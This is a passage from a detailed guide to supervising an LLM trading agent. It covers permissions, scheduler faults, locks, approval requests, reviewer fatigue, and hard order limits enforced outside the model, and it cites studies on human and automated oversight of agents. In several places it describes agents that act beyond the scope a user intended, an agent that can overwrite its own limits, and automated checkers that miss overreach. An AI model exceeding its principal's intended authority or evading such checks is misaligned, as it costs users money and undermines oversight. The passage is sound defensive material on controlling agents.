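A permission can also expire when the system changes. The developer wjatx's *mandate* is an agent that traded options in a paper account during a one-week contest. Before its schedules could start, a person had to run a setup procedure that signed the agent's written strategy and its dollar caps. If anyone changes either one without signing again, the software suspends every trading permission before the next run. Hale could build a simple version by storing a hash with each permission. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. If the hash of the instructions, the code or the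 model's version name no longer matches, the runner stops sending orders. As wjatx acknowledges, anyone with the signing key can sign whatever they like, so the agent must not have access to it.

If Hale is in hospital when the unattended schedule expires on 3 April, the agent will need her approval to sell, and she may be unable to give it. The stop order on the software shares will still work because the broker holds it, but the retailer shares have no such order. She should place one before she starts the schedule, or accept that those shares may go unsold for a while. She may also start renewing out of habit, particularly if renewal takes a single click. Requiring her to complete the written review first makes that less likely.

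### When the timer goes wrong

Once the permissions are on, the timer can cause faults. It can start a cycle while another is running, start one late or not at all, or start one on a day when the exchange is closed.

Suppose the account holds six shares of a retailer, worth $300, and the agent needs six more to reach the $600 in its instructions. The model provider is slow, so the cycle that starts at 10:00 is still waiting for an answer when the next one starts at 11:30. Both cycles read the account when it held six shares, so each buys six more. The account ends up with 18 shares, worth $900, although each order was correct on its own and the two together stayed within the day's $600 limit.

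A lock prevents this. It is a marker that only one run can hold at a time, and a run that can't get it stops. The runner has to check the lock and take it in one indivisible step, because otherwise two runs can both find it free and go ahead. Before release, AllPath's reviewer found a fault of this type that could have executed the same order twice. The lock must also cover the whole account, because a lock file on Hale's new laptop won't stop a forgotten runner on the old one. The Agentic Trading Lab keeps its lock on the server, which rejects a second live run on the same account wherever the request comes from.

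A run that hangs can hold its lock indefinitely and block later runs, so each run needs a time limit. When the limit passes, a separate process should end the run. If it only released the lock, the stuck run could resume later and trade at the same time as a newer one.

Missed runs are common on home computers. During the eight-day *mandate* contest, a broken broker connection stopped the agent for 90 minutes of market hours, outages at the model provider ended three runs before they did anything, and the laptop slept with its lid closed on the last day. This is only one machine over a short period, but these are ordinary faults.

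Some timers, including the one built into macOS, start a missed job as soon as the computer wakes. If Hale opened her laptop at 16:20, the 15:30 cycle would start after the close, and any market order it placed would wait for the next morning's opening price. A timer that ran every missed cycle in turn would be worse, because the agent could trade four times in a few minutes under instructions written for four different times of day. The runner should record a missed cycle and wait for the next one. Skipping a cycle that would have sold a falling share can increase the loss, which is another reason to leave stop orders with the broker.

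A retry can duplicate an order even when only one cycle is running. The runner sends an order for six shares, the broker accepts it, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. After ten seconds the runner treats the request as failed and sends it again, so the broker now has two orders for six shares.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. The runner has to record the key before it sends the order and reuse it for the retry, because a retry with a new key would be treated as a new order. The key should also leave out the number of shares, since the model may propose five shares instead of six if a cycle crashes and restarts. A key built from the date, the cycle, the stock and the direction (buy or sell) allows only one purchase of each stock per cycle. The Lab accepts such keys but doesn't require them,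 so a program that calls it directly has to supply one.

Hale's first unattended month includes a market holiday and a clock change. The exchanges close on Good Friday, 26 March 2027. A timer set to run every weekday would run all four cycles that day on Thursday's closing prices, and any orders could wait until Monday. New York also moves its clocks forward on Sunday 14 March. If Hale's runner is on a rented server that keeps UTC (the reference time, which never shifts for summer), from that Monday the 10:00 cycle will start at 11:00 New York time and the 15:30 cycle at 16:30, half an hour after the close. The timer should be set to the named New York time zone and check the exchange's calendar, which also lists the days with an early close at 13:00.

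Together, the remedies fit in a short program:

```
when the timer fires:
    now = current time in New York
    if the timer permission is off or expired: stop
    if the exchange calendar shows the market closed now: stop
    slot = the scheduled time that passed in the last 10 minutes
    if there is no such slot: record "missed, not run"; stop

    try to take the account's lock, in one indivisible step
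    if another run holds it: record "overlap"; stop
    if this slot already has a run on record: release the lock; stop
    record that this slot has started
    have a separate process end this run after 20 minutes

    read the account and ask the model for proposals
    for each proposal that passes the checks:
        key = date + slot + share + "buy" or "sell"
        if the key is already on record: skip this proposal
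        record the key and the order
        if the sending permission is off: mark the order "dry run"
        else if the no-approval permission is off: queue for approval
        else: send the order with its key
              if no reply arrives: resend once, with the same key
    release the lock
```

If the runner crashes between recording an order and sending it, the order never goes out, because the program won't run the same slot twice. This rule sometimes loses an order but avoids sending duplicates. AllPath's developers made the same choice for messages from the operator, where a crash loses one visible message but never repeats one that might propose an order. For Hale, a lost purchase usually matters little, since the next cycle can propose it again. The program's resend is safe only with a broker that honours such keys. With any other broker, the runner has to look for the order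 in the account before resending it.

Hale can cause most of these faults on purpose during paper trading. She can start two runs at once, close the laptop at 9:55, disconnect the network just after an order goes out, and give the runner a false date of 26 March. In each case the record should show one order or none.

### Different permissions at different times of day

The timer permission doesn't have to be the same for every cycle. STEWARD divides the trading day into six kinds of session, all in New York time, although most of its developers work in Singapore:

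| Time | What the session does | What it may trade |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–09:15 | Analyses new company filings | Nothing |
| 09:30–12:00 | Researches, decides and places orders | Buys and sells |
| Every 30 minutes, 09:30–16:00 | Checks the day's loss, without a language model | Sells everything after a 3 per cent loss |
| 13:00–14:30 | Reviews the holdings | Sells only |
| 15:30–16:00 | Reviews the holdings again | Sells only |
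| 20:00–22:00 | Reconciles fills and grades the day's decisions | Nothing |

A session runs at most once a day, under a lock, and the system ends it after 20 minutes. If the agent that chooses the positions fails in the morning, the session stops without placing orders and tries again half an hour later. STEWARD therefore allows a late start, but only within a fixed window. The system records each order before sending it. Over 102 trading days from April to September 2026, the median morning session took about ten minutes, and all of them finished within the limit. This suggests that 20 minutes is long enough for this system, but it also means that no morning run in the record was cut off while placing orders.

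Only the morning session may open positions, which limits the cost of a repeated error. The agent that misread its instruction about the retailer could spend $4,800 in two days, but only $1,200 if buying were restricted to the 10:00 cycle. However, an agent with a good reason to buy at 13:30 has to wait until the next morning.

Selling carries risk too. Feng, Lau and colleagues found that the shares STEWARD's agents chose to sell had earned about $800, and would have gained another $19,900 if the account had kept them until the end of the study. Part of that missed gain reflects a market that rose over those months. A sell-only session keeps an account from taking on new risk, but an agent can still make a bad decision, so Hale shouldn't exempt these sessions from her other checks.

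### What Robinhood switches on by default

Many retail customers won't write a runner, and will depend on whatever their broker has set up. Robinhood offers two arrangements, and they handle approval very differently:

| | Outside agent that the customer connects | Agent in Robinhood's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Running on a timer | The customer arranges it elsewhere | Loops, listed as "Coming soon" |
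| Sending orders | From a separate account that the customer funds | From a separate account that the customer funds |
| Sending without approval | Possible if the customer tells the agent not to ask | Off until the customer turns approvals off |

Robinhood advertises that customers can review each trade before its own agents place it, "with approvals turned on by default", but customers can turn approvals off. Robinhood's *Friday Agent Agreement*, written for a testing period, makes the customer responsible for whether the setting is on and for every trade placed while it is off. It also warns that the setting might not work during testing, so the agent could trade without approval. Before relying on such a setting, Hale should ask the agent to buy one cheap share and check that the order doesn't reach the market until she approves it.

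Whether an outside agent waits for approval depends largely on the customer's instructions. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has asked it to act without approval. A prompt is an unreliable way to control this permission, because a language model can misinterpret an instruction or stop following it. Robinhood gives agents separate tools for simulating and placing orders. If the customer's AI software can disable individual tools, Hale can leave the simulation tool on and turn the order tool off. The agent then can't place orders through that connection, regardless of its prompt.

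The separate account limits how much money the agent can trade with. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can trade only in that account, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

Defaults also vary between products of the same company, so someone who has used one product can't assume that the next has the same protection. When Robinhood (2026) opened its systems to outside agents in May, it also launched a credit card for them, and customers who wanted to approve each card purchase had to opt in.

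Robinhood's product page lists Loops as a future in-app feature that would let an agent research and trade "continuously or on a schedule". When it arrives, customers should check whether trade approvals stay on after they switch on a loop. Customers of other brokers, such as eToro or Webull, can ask the same question. They can also ask whether the broker's own system holds an order until they approve it, or whether the agent is only instructed to wait for approval.

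### Who answers for the orders

Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all risk for orders that their agents place, and have to monitor their positions and make sure the agent is working as intended. Robinhood states that it doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit the third-party agents. At the May launch, it promised that its support staff could compare what a customer had asked an agent to do with what the agent did, and help to resolve disputes. That could help Hale establish what went wrong, but it doesn't commit Robinhood to paying for the loss.

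Some US politicians doubt this division is adequate. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission for the agency's view of such trading. They raised brokers' duties and the accountability of the companies that develop the AI.

FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI to its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025 according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). That section, *GenAI*, warns that agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". It also lists acting without human approval as a risk, and suggests that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's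 actions. The guidance is for firms that use or build agents, and doesn't settle what a broker owes a customer who connects one. Ruppert's later post for FINRA, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, includes trade execution among the uses that firms are starting to explore, and notes that it creates no new legal requirements.

Hale's three permissions can keep an agent within its "actual" authority, for example by blocking an order when the sending permission is off, but not within the authority she "intended" to give. The agent that buys $600 of the retailer every cycle may have all three permissions and exceed none of them. To stop it, she needs a limit on position size, or a person who reads the order and knows what the instruction meant.

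## What human approval catches and what it costs

A person who reads every order can catch a mistake only if it is visible in the request and the person is still paying attention. The price can also move while an order waits for approval. AllPath, the paper-trading agent described earlier, provides some evidence on both points, because its operator first approved the agent's changes to its own trading rules and later let them take effect automatically. Zhang knows of no earlier published account of a working language-model trading agent run under both arrangements.

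### AllPath with and without approval

Each night after the market closes, a language model reviews AllPath's day. It starts from a code-generated summary that includes the day's fills and the full text of every strategy. By default, it can then take up to 12 steps to look things up. It can't place or approve orders, and it can change how the system trades only by proposing a revision to a strategy's reasoning or rules.

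In the first period, each of these proposals waited for the operator. In the second, a proposal took effect if it had a higher version number and passed the two code checks described earlier, which confirmed that the file was unchanged and that the authorisation and status were untouched. The agent worked on a paper account throughout. From 14 September it also reviewed a "shadow" account, a private record of the operator's real holdings that can't send orders.

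| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 11–27 August | Evening of 27 August to 2 October |
| Changes the agent proposed at night | 6 | 56 (32 paper, 24 shadow) |
| Changes that took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Operator's rejections | 2 | None possible in advance |
| Code's rejections | 0 | 0 |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median 8.8 hours, range 11 minutes to 80.7 hours | About two minutes |

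The code checks rejected nothing, but this is poor evidence that the 56 changes were good, because none of the three checks tests whether a rule makes sense. The two proposals the operator rejected had also passed these checks. Chip stocks had risen above the planned purchase prices, and the agent proposed buying near the current price instead. The operator believed that chip stocks move in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall again. Code couldn't have rejected the proposals for that reason, and the agent had no information about the operator's belief.

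Zhang doesn't report whether the rejected purchases would have made money, so the operator may have been wrong to reject them. The operator also recalled the reason for rejecting them two to three weeks afterwards. A rejection like this is still useful, because the operator can add the missing belief to the agent's instructions.

Approval also delayed a good change. The agent found that an Nvidia strategy limited its purchases with conditions such as "position weight below 12", meaning 12 per cent, but the system stored 12 per cent as 0.12. That limit would not have stopped a purchase until the position reached 1,200 per cent of the account. The limits had no effect until the operator approved the agent's correction.

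In the second period, the operator reviewed the changes after they had taken effect. The agent added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were copies of one rule, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed on 8 September. The operator therefore rejected at most eight separate ideas, and the median depends heavily on that one batch. The operator never restored a condition that the agent had changed. Those changes may have been sound, or the operator may have found a new rule easier to notice than a new number in an old one.

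Changes the agent proposed in conversation still needed approval during those five weeks. The operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced three. The operator had taken part in those conversations and probably asked for many of the changes, so the low rejection rate isn't a good guide to how often the operator would reject changes the agent proposes on its own.

The comparison can't show whether approval made the account safer. The two periods came one after the other, in different markets, and the agent proposed different changes in each. Two rejections out of six are compatible with a long-run rejection rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. The study also had only one operator and used no real money, and Zhang reports no returns. A trigger that would have brought approval back after a large fall in the account never fired. Most of the evidence concerns rule changes,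 since only twelve stock orders went through approval. Zhang accordingly claims only that these events happened, not that either arrangement was safer.

### What an approval request should contain

Suppose Ruth Hale's agent has reached the approved-orders stage with its misreading of "keep about $600 in the retailer" still undetected. On Thursday it buys six shares at 10:00 and six at 11:30, which brings the position to the intended $600. On Friday at 10:00 it proposes six more. If the request shows only "Buy 6 shares of the retailer at no more than $50", it looks exactly like the two that Hale correctly approved on Thursday. A fuller request exposes the mistake:

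| Part of the request | Friday, as Hale reads it at 10:40 |
|---|---|
| Order | Buy 6 shares of the retailer at no more than $50 each, $300 in all |
| Instruction | "keep about $600 in the retailer" |
| Price | $49.80 when the agent proposed the order, $49.95 now (up 0.3 per cent) |
| Position now | 12 shares, $599, with no open orders |
| Position after the order | 18 shares, $899, about 9 per cent of the account |
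| Agent's reason | "Adds to the retailer as instructed" |
| Expiry | 11:15, before the next cycle |

Hale sees the error when reading the instruction and the resulting position together. AllPath's order screen does not show the resulting position, but it displays price changes well. In its demonstration data, a rule to buy AMD below $155 fires at $154.62, and by the time the operator looks, the price is $164.15, or 6.2 per cent higher. The operator can see at once that the reason for the purchase no longer applies.

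*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment which suggests that this kind of context helps. In it, 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file that contained the raw invoices. Like Friday's purchase, the request looked acceptable until the reviewer knew what had happened before it.

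| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to state the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them better had an uncertain further effect, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that participants using a new display of an agent's requirements and assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but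 their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

The facts in a request should come from the runner and the broker. If the model supplies them and has misread the instruction, it may also describe the order as correcting a shortfall. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that never relies on the agent's own account of its actions. Hale can still read the agent's reason, preferably after the figures.

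Approval has to apply to the exact order Hale saw. When she accepts it, the runner should read the current account, open orders, price and remaining limits, then send the stored order without asking the model again, because a second answer might differ. If the price has moved by more than, say, 1 per cent, or the position has changed, the runner should show her a new request instead. AllPath's developers found a related fault before release. The agent could draft two revisions from the same version of a strategy, and if the operator approved one that tightened a stop-loss and then the other, the second approval would silently undo the first.

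An approval request's expiry time should suit the agent's schedule. AllPath's approval links last 24 hours, so in the four-cycle account a link sent at 10:00 would still work after three more cycles. With an 11:15 expiry, an unanswered request lapses before the agent reads the account again at 11:30. The runner then records the request as expired and sends nothing.

A rejection needs a clear scope too. If Hale rejects Friday's purchase of six shares, the agent might propose five at 11:30. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests from an agent. The agent then continued in a different way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits they had intended. Hale's screen could therefore offer two kinds of rejection, one for this order only and one for all purchases of the retailer's shares until she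 lifts the block.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help an operator decide whether to review a type of order. It is only illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. Review pays when:

p × q × L > c + D

- p is the chance that an order is bad.
- q is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad order.
- L is the loss avoided by catching it.
- c is the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time.
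- D is the average cost of the delay.

Suppose 2 per cent of orders are bad, the reviewer catches half of those, and each review costs $3 in time and delay. If catching a bad order avoids a $500 loss, a review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5 on average, which is more than it costs. If a cap on order size reduces the possible loss to $50, a review saves only 50 cents, a sixth of its cost. Reviews break even when catching a bad order avoids a $300 loss.

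L is usually much smaller than the value of the order. If Hale wrongly buys $300 of a large company's shares and sells them after a 5 per cent fall, she loses $15. At the same p and q, reviewing that order is worth 15 cents. But a single review can also stop a repeated error. In the earlier example without limits, the misread instruction led the agent to put $4,800 into the retailer in two days, $4,200 more than intended. A 10 per cent fall would cost $420 on the excess. Catching the error at the start would therefore be worth far more than avoiding the loss on the first order alone, so L has to include losses on later orders with the same fault, up to the time when somebody would notice anyway.

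D is hard to estimate because a delay can improve the price as well as worsen it. It matters most for orders that respond to a particular price. AllPath's agent wrote in a note that approvals took about 20 to 120 minutes, so some fills missed their trigger prices. In one case, a rule to sell shares of the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, about 1.1 per cent lower. On a $300 sale, that would cost about $3.40, more than the whole $3 in the example.

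The rule leaves out the good orders that a reviewer sometimes rejects and the information that reviews provide. In the best version of the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants rejected about 14 per cent of legitimate requests. Before her agent has traded real money, Hale doesn't know whether p is 2 per cent or 20 per cent, and reading the first few dozen orders helps her find out. The approved-orders stage can therefore be worthwhile even if few of its reviews save money by themselves.

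### Approving out of habit

The most uncertain number in the rule may be q, the share of bad orders the reviewer catches. With a $500 loss and the other figures unchanged, the reviewer has to catch at least 30 per cent of bad orders for review to be worth its cost. People who approve an agent's actions all day can catch a much smaller share.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In each session, one permission request was secretly replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. With q at 13.6 per cent, the $3 review in the example would be worth $1.36.

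Anthropic published these results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Hale would with her own money. The percentages may not carry over to trading, but the decline during a session is a concern for anyone who plans to approve dozens of orders a day. Reviewing trivial orders can also make the reviewer worse at catching serious ones, and the rule doesn't account for that.

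In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93 per cent reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that share were harmless. The test with planted commands is more informative because the researchers knew which requests were bad.

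*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also tested human approval on actions known to be unwanted. People without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day, with no real money involved. Nobody had asked for seven of the agent's 18 actions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unwanted ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, and roughly a third of them let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that wasn't part of the task.

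Another 35 participants in Yan's study first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the unwanted actions came up for approval, these participants accepted 133 of 199, or 67 per cent. Choosing "ask" postponed the decision but did not make it stricter. The researcher recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the counts within each group.

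Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. So if Hale approves 40 orders in a row, she can't assume that all 40 were good. She needs to check them against her instructions later, when she isn't in a hurry.

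Reviewers can't reliably judge how attentive they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects, and some misinterpreted evidence in front of them.

Hale could measure her own q by planting bad orders. A friend could write ten requests that break her instructions in different ways, and the runner could mix them in with real ones over several weeks. The code must mark these requests so that they can never reach the broker, even if she approves them. If she catches only three, approval is protecting her less than she thinks. Ten requests give only a rough estimate, but knowing that some requests are wrong may also keep her more alert.

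### Permanent approval or review afterwards

Some operators may prefer to approve every order indefinitely. Their best argument is that a fill is usually final. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that current agents typically work from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result, which may be fine for a draft report but not for a trade. A person may also know something that the instructions omit, as AllPath's operator did about chip stocks.

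The cost of reviewing orders adds up, however. Under Hale's first limits, the agent can fill two $300 orders a day. If it did so on all of the year's roughly 250 trading days, reviews at $3 each would cost $1,500, or 15 per cent of her account. Few strategies are likely to earn that much. If she enjoys the work, she may not count her time as a cost, but she would still have to be available around each cycle, and some orders would expire while she was busy.

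Reviewing orders afterwards lets the operator see them together. Three purchases of the retailer in one evening's list are easier to recognise as a mistake than three separate requests on a phone. AllPath's operator found a fault in the trading record by reading the journal, after every automatic check had missed it. But later review can be slow, and a delay of eight days, as with AllPath, would be too long for an agent that can repeat a bad purchase at every cycle.

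A second language model could check each order without getting tired, much like Anthropic's automated review. But in an earlier evaluation, that system missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Hale's agent makes a similar mistake when it reads "keep about $600" as permission to buy $600 each time, and a second model could make it too. An automated check is a useful addition, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

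Approving a plan is a compromise between approving every order and approving none. On Sunday, Hale could approve a list of target positions for the week, such as $600 in the retailer and $900 in a bank. The runner would then send orders that move the account towards those targets, and would hold any others for her approval. She may take this one larger decision more seriously than many small ones. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans. Some of the rejections were probably requests for improvement, so they don't show that people catch 39 per cent of bad plans.

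For small share orders in Hale's account, later review is easier to justify once the approval stage has shown that the agent interprets its instructions correctly. It also requires limits that keep L small, and Hale has to do the review every evening. If she expects to skip it for a week at a time, she should keep approving orders or stop the agent while she is away.

### Actions that should keep an approver longest

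The decision rule favours approval for actions that are rare and could cause large losses. There are few of them, so reviewing them takes little time and is less likely to become a habit. For Hale, they include:

- **Changes to limits, permissions, the model or the broker login.** One bad change can affect every later order.
- **Changes to the standing instructions or the agent's own rules.** These can also cause a long series of bad orders, as the misread retailer instruction shows.
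- **Trading a new kind of instrument.** An option can lose its entire value, and a short sale (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) can lose more than the account holds.
- **Moving money out of the account.** After a bad purchase, Hale still owns shares that she can sell, but after a transfer to the wrong person she may have nothing.
- **Unusually large orders and first purchases of a company.** Earlier orders provide little evidence about how the agent handles them.
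- **Restarting after a fault.** The agent that caused the fault shouldn't decide that it has been fixed.

*Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. A stop order that Hale has already placed with the broker is a sensible exception. The sale can't be undone, but she approved its terms in advance, and waiting for a second approval while the price falls could cost far more than the review would save.

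## Order limits the model cannot change

Letting small orders skip human approval makes sense only if the orders stay small. A hard limit is a cap that code or the broker enforces and the model can't change. Unlike a tired reviewer, it works as well on the thousandth order as on the first, but it blocks only mistakes the operator could describe in numbers.

### Six checks between proposal and broker

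When the model proposes a purchase, Ruth Hale's runner checks it against six limits. If the purchase breaks any of them, the runner records a refusal and does not send the order.

| Check | Hale's setting | A mistake it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | 20 named US shares | Buying a company with a similar ticker symbol |
| Order size | $300 | Buying 600 shares instead of six |
| Price band | Within 2 per cent of the latest quote | Offering $55 for a $50 share |
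| Position size | $700 in any one company | Buying the same share again every day |
| Orders per day | Four purchases, $600 in all | Sending small orders in a loop |
| Daily loss | No purchases after a $200 fall since the last close | Buying all day while prices drop |

The position limit finally stops the agent that misreads "keep about $600 in the retailer". After Thursday's two $300 purchases, a third on Friday would bring the position to about $900, which is over the limit, so the runner rejects it. The limit counts open orders as well as shares already held.

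A position can also exceed its limit without a purchase. The software shares were already worth $3,600 before Hale set the limit, and a $600 holding in the retailer grows to $720 if the share price rises 20 per cent. In both cases the limit should block further purchases but not force a sale.

The price band works only if every order has a price, so Hale's runner accepts only limit orders from the model.

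The daily loss check is less firm than the other five because the runner calculates the loss only when a cycle starts, so the account can fall well past $200 between 11:30 and 13:30, or overnight. The calculation must also exclude deposits. If Hale adds $500 on a day when her shares lose $300, the account is worth $200 more than at the last close, and simply comparing the two values would show no loss.

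### Prompt, runner or broker

Hale could write the $300 limit in the agent's instructions, in the runner's code or, if her broker allows it, in the account settings.

A number in the instructions influences the model but doesn't bind it. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, in which 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrencies with their users' money for 21 days. Before launch, the developers moved one sentence about the 2.3 per cent trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of the model's written reasoning that cited fees rose from 3 to 74 per cent, although the wording and the model stayed the same. In another test, the prompt gave percentages as loose guidance on how often to hold off from trading, and agents on the highest activity setting traded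 less than those on the middle one.

DX Terminal Pro kept its hard limits outside the prompt. A slider for trade size only influenced the model, while code enforced a maximum trade size, a maximum slippage and a list of permitted tokens. The agent could not withdraw money or change settings. But users could set the maximum trade anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent, and at 100 per cent it restricted very little.

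Limits in the runner still apply when the model makes a mistake, but they can fail if the runner does. For example, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, found that the software the broker Webull publishes for connecting agents contains limits on the value and quantity of an order, but neither of the functions that check option orders calls them. In OpenProphet, an open-source trading agent, all the limits are stored in one object, which the agent can overwrite with a single call.

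Reading the code or its documentation may not reveal such a fault. Hale can test for it in paper trading by giving the runner a proposal for $301 and checking that the runner rejects it. She should test each limit this way, and again after every change to the code. The runner should also read the day's purchases from the broker's records rather than its own memory, because a counter that resets at every restart would allow another $600 of purchases each time.

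If the runner's checks fail completely, three protections remain at the broker:

- The agent can spend only the money in its account, provided that the account can't borrow.
- The broker refuses options and short sales if the account has no permission for them.
- Stop orders that the broker already holds keep working.

None of these replaces the $300 order limit or the $700 position limit. Hale can ask whether her broker offers settings for those limits. If it doesn't, she can put them in a second, much smaller program and give only that program the broker login, so every order from the runner has to pass through it. Wang and Saxena describe an agent with a similar order gateway. The gateway's code can open positions only by buying, caps spending, and refuses to sell more than the account holds.

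### How much can build up between human checks

How much the agent can spend before Hale next looks depends on the number of orders it can place as well as the limit on each one. If she allows two orders of $500 in each cycle, with four cycles a day and no daily limit, the agent can spend 2 × $500 × 4 = $4,000 a day. Over three days the limits would allow $12,000, more than the account contains. The agent could spend the $6,400 in cash, sell the software shares for $3,600 and spend that too.

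A daily limit of $1,000 reduces the three-day total to $3,000. In general, the most that the agent can spend between two checks is:

E = min(B, d × min(C, n × s × k))

- B is the money the agent can use, including the proceeds of sales.
- d is the number of trading days between checks.
- C is the daily limit on purchases.
- n is the number of orders allowed per cycle.
- s is the largest order allowed.
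- k is the number of cycles per day.

| Trading days without a check | No daily limit | $1,000 daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Even with the daily limit, the whole account is at risk if Hale takes a two-week holiday. She can avoid this by adding an allowance that refills only when she completes a review. If the allowance is $3,000, the agent stops buying once it has spent that much, however long she is away.

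Checking after the close each day limits the agent to spending $1,000 between checks. If Hale checks at noon instead, the agent could spend one day's $1,000 that afternoon and the next day's $1,000 the following morning, for a total of $2,000 before the next check.

The formula holds only if the runner deducts an order from the limit when it sends the order, not when the order fills. If the runner counted only fills, the agent could place $1,000 of buy orders each day at prices slightly below the market and leave them open until someone cancels them. A sudden fall could then fill them all within minutes. Sales shouldn't restore the day's allowance, because the agent could then buy and sell the same shares repeatedly and lose a little each time.

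E is also the most the account can lose on the new shares. The formula doesn't cover losses on shares Hale already owned.

A faulty runner can make C, n, s and k meaningless, but it can't increase B if the account doesn't allow borrowing. The most reliable way to limit the agent to $3,000 is therefore to keep only $3,000 in its account.

### Adjusting order size to volatility

A limit in dollars allows the same size of position in a stable share as in a volatile one. If one share typically moves 1 per cent a day and another 5 per cent, a $300 position gains or loses about $3 a day in the first and $15 in the second. A model could adjust for this when it chooses how much to buy, but the agents in the largest available record didn't.

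*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers DXAP, a fleet of user-created agents, from 8 June to 15 August 2026. The fleet included 500 to 599 agents over time, with 91 to 117 active at once. Users set five sliders, including one for risk, and wrote a strategy in ordinary language. The agents woke every 15 minutes to four hours, or when a condition they had set was met. Most traded a simulated $10,000 at live prices, and a few traded real money.

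They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. A trader can hold a position larger than the money they put up, and leverage is the ratio between the two. At five times leverage, $1,000 supports a $5,000 position, and a 20 per cent move against the trader wipes out the $1,000. The exchange closes, or liquidates, the position shortly before that point.

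The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had moved from hour to hour over the previous day:

| | Calmest group | Most volatile group |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly move | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median position size | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was also 5.0 in the four groups between these. It depended mainly on how users configured their agents, so their settings didn't adjust for volatility either. The 205 liquidations made up 3.2 per cent of positions but 74 per cent of gross losses. Returns still worsened with volatility after the researchers removed the liquidations, so these were only part of the problem.

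The developers had also tried to fix the problem in the prompt by asking the model to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. It did so in 45 per cent of the turns in which it opened a position, but chose the same sizes anyway, so a model can state a risk correctly and still take it. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8 per cent of the time, against 1.2 per cent for the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the liquidations. Barton and colleagues think that agents stated it more often when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

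Nearly all the active agents used one model, qwen3.7-plus, and a different model might choose sizes more carefully. The simulator also liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have, so real liquidation rates would probably have been higher.

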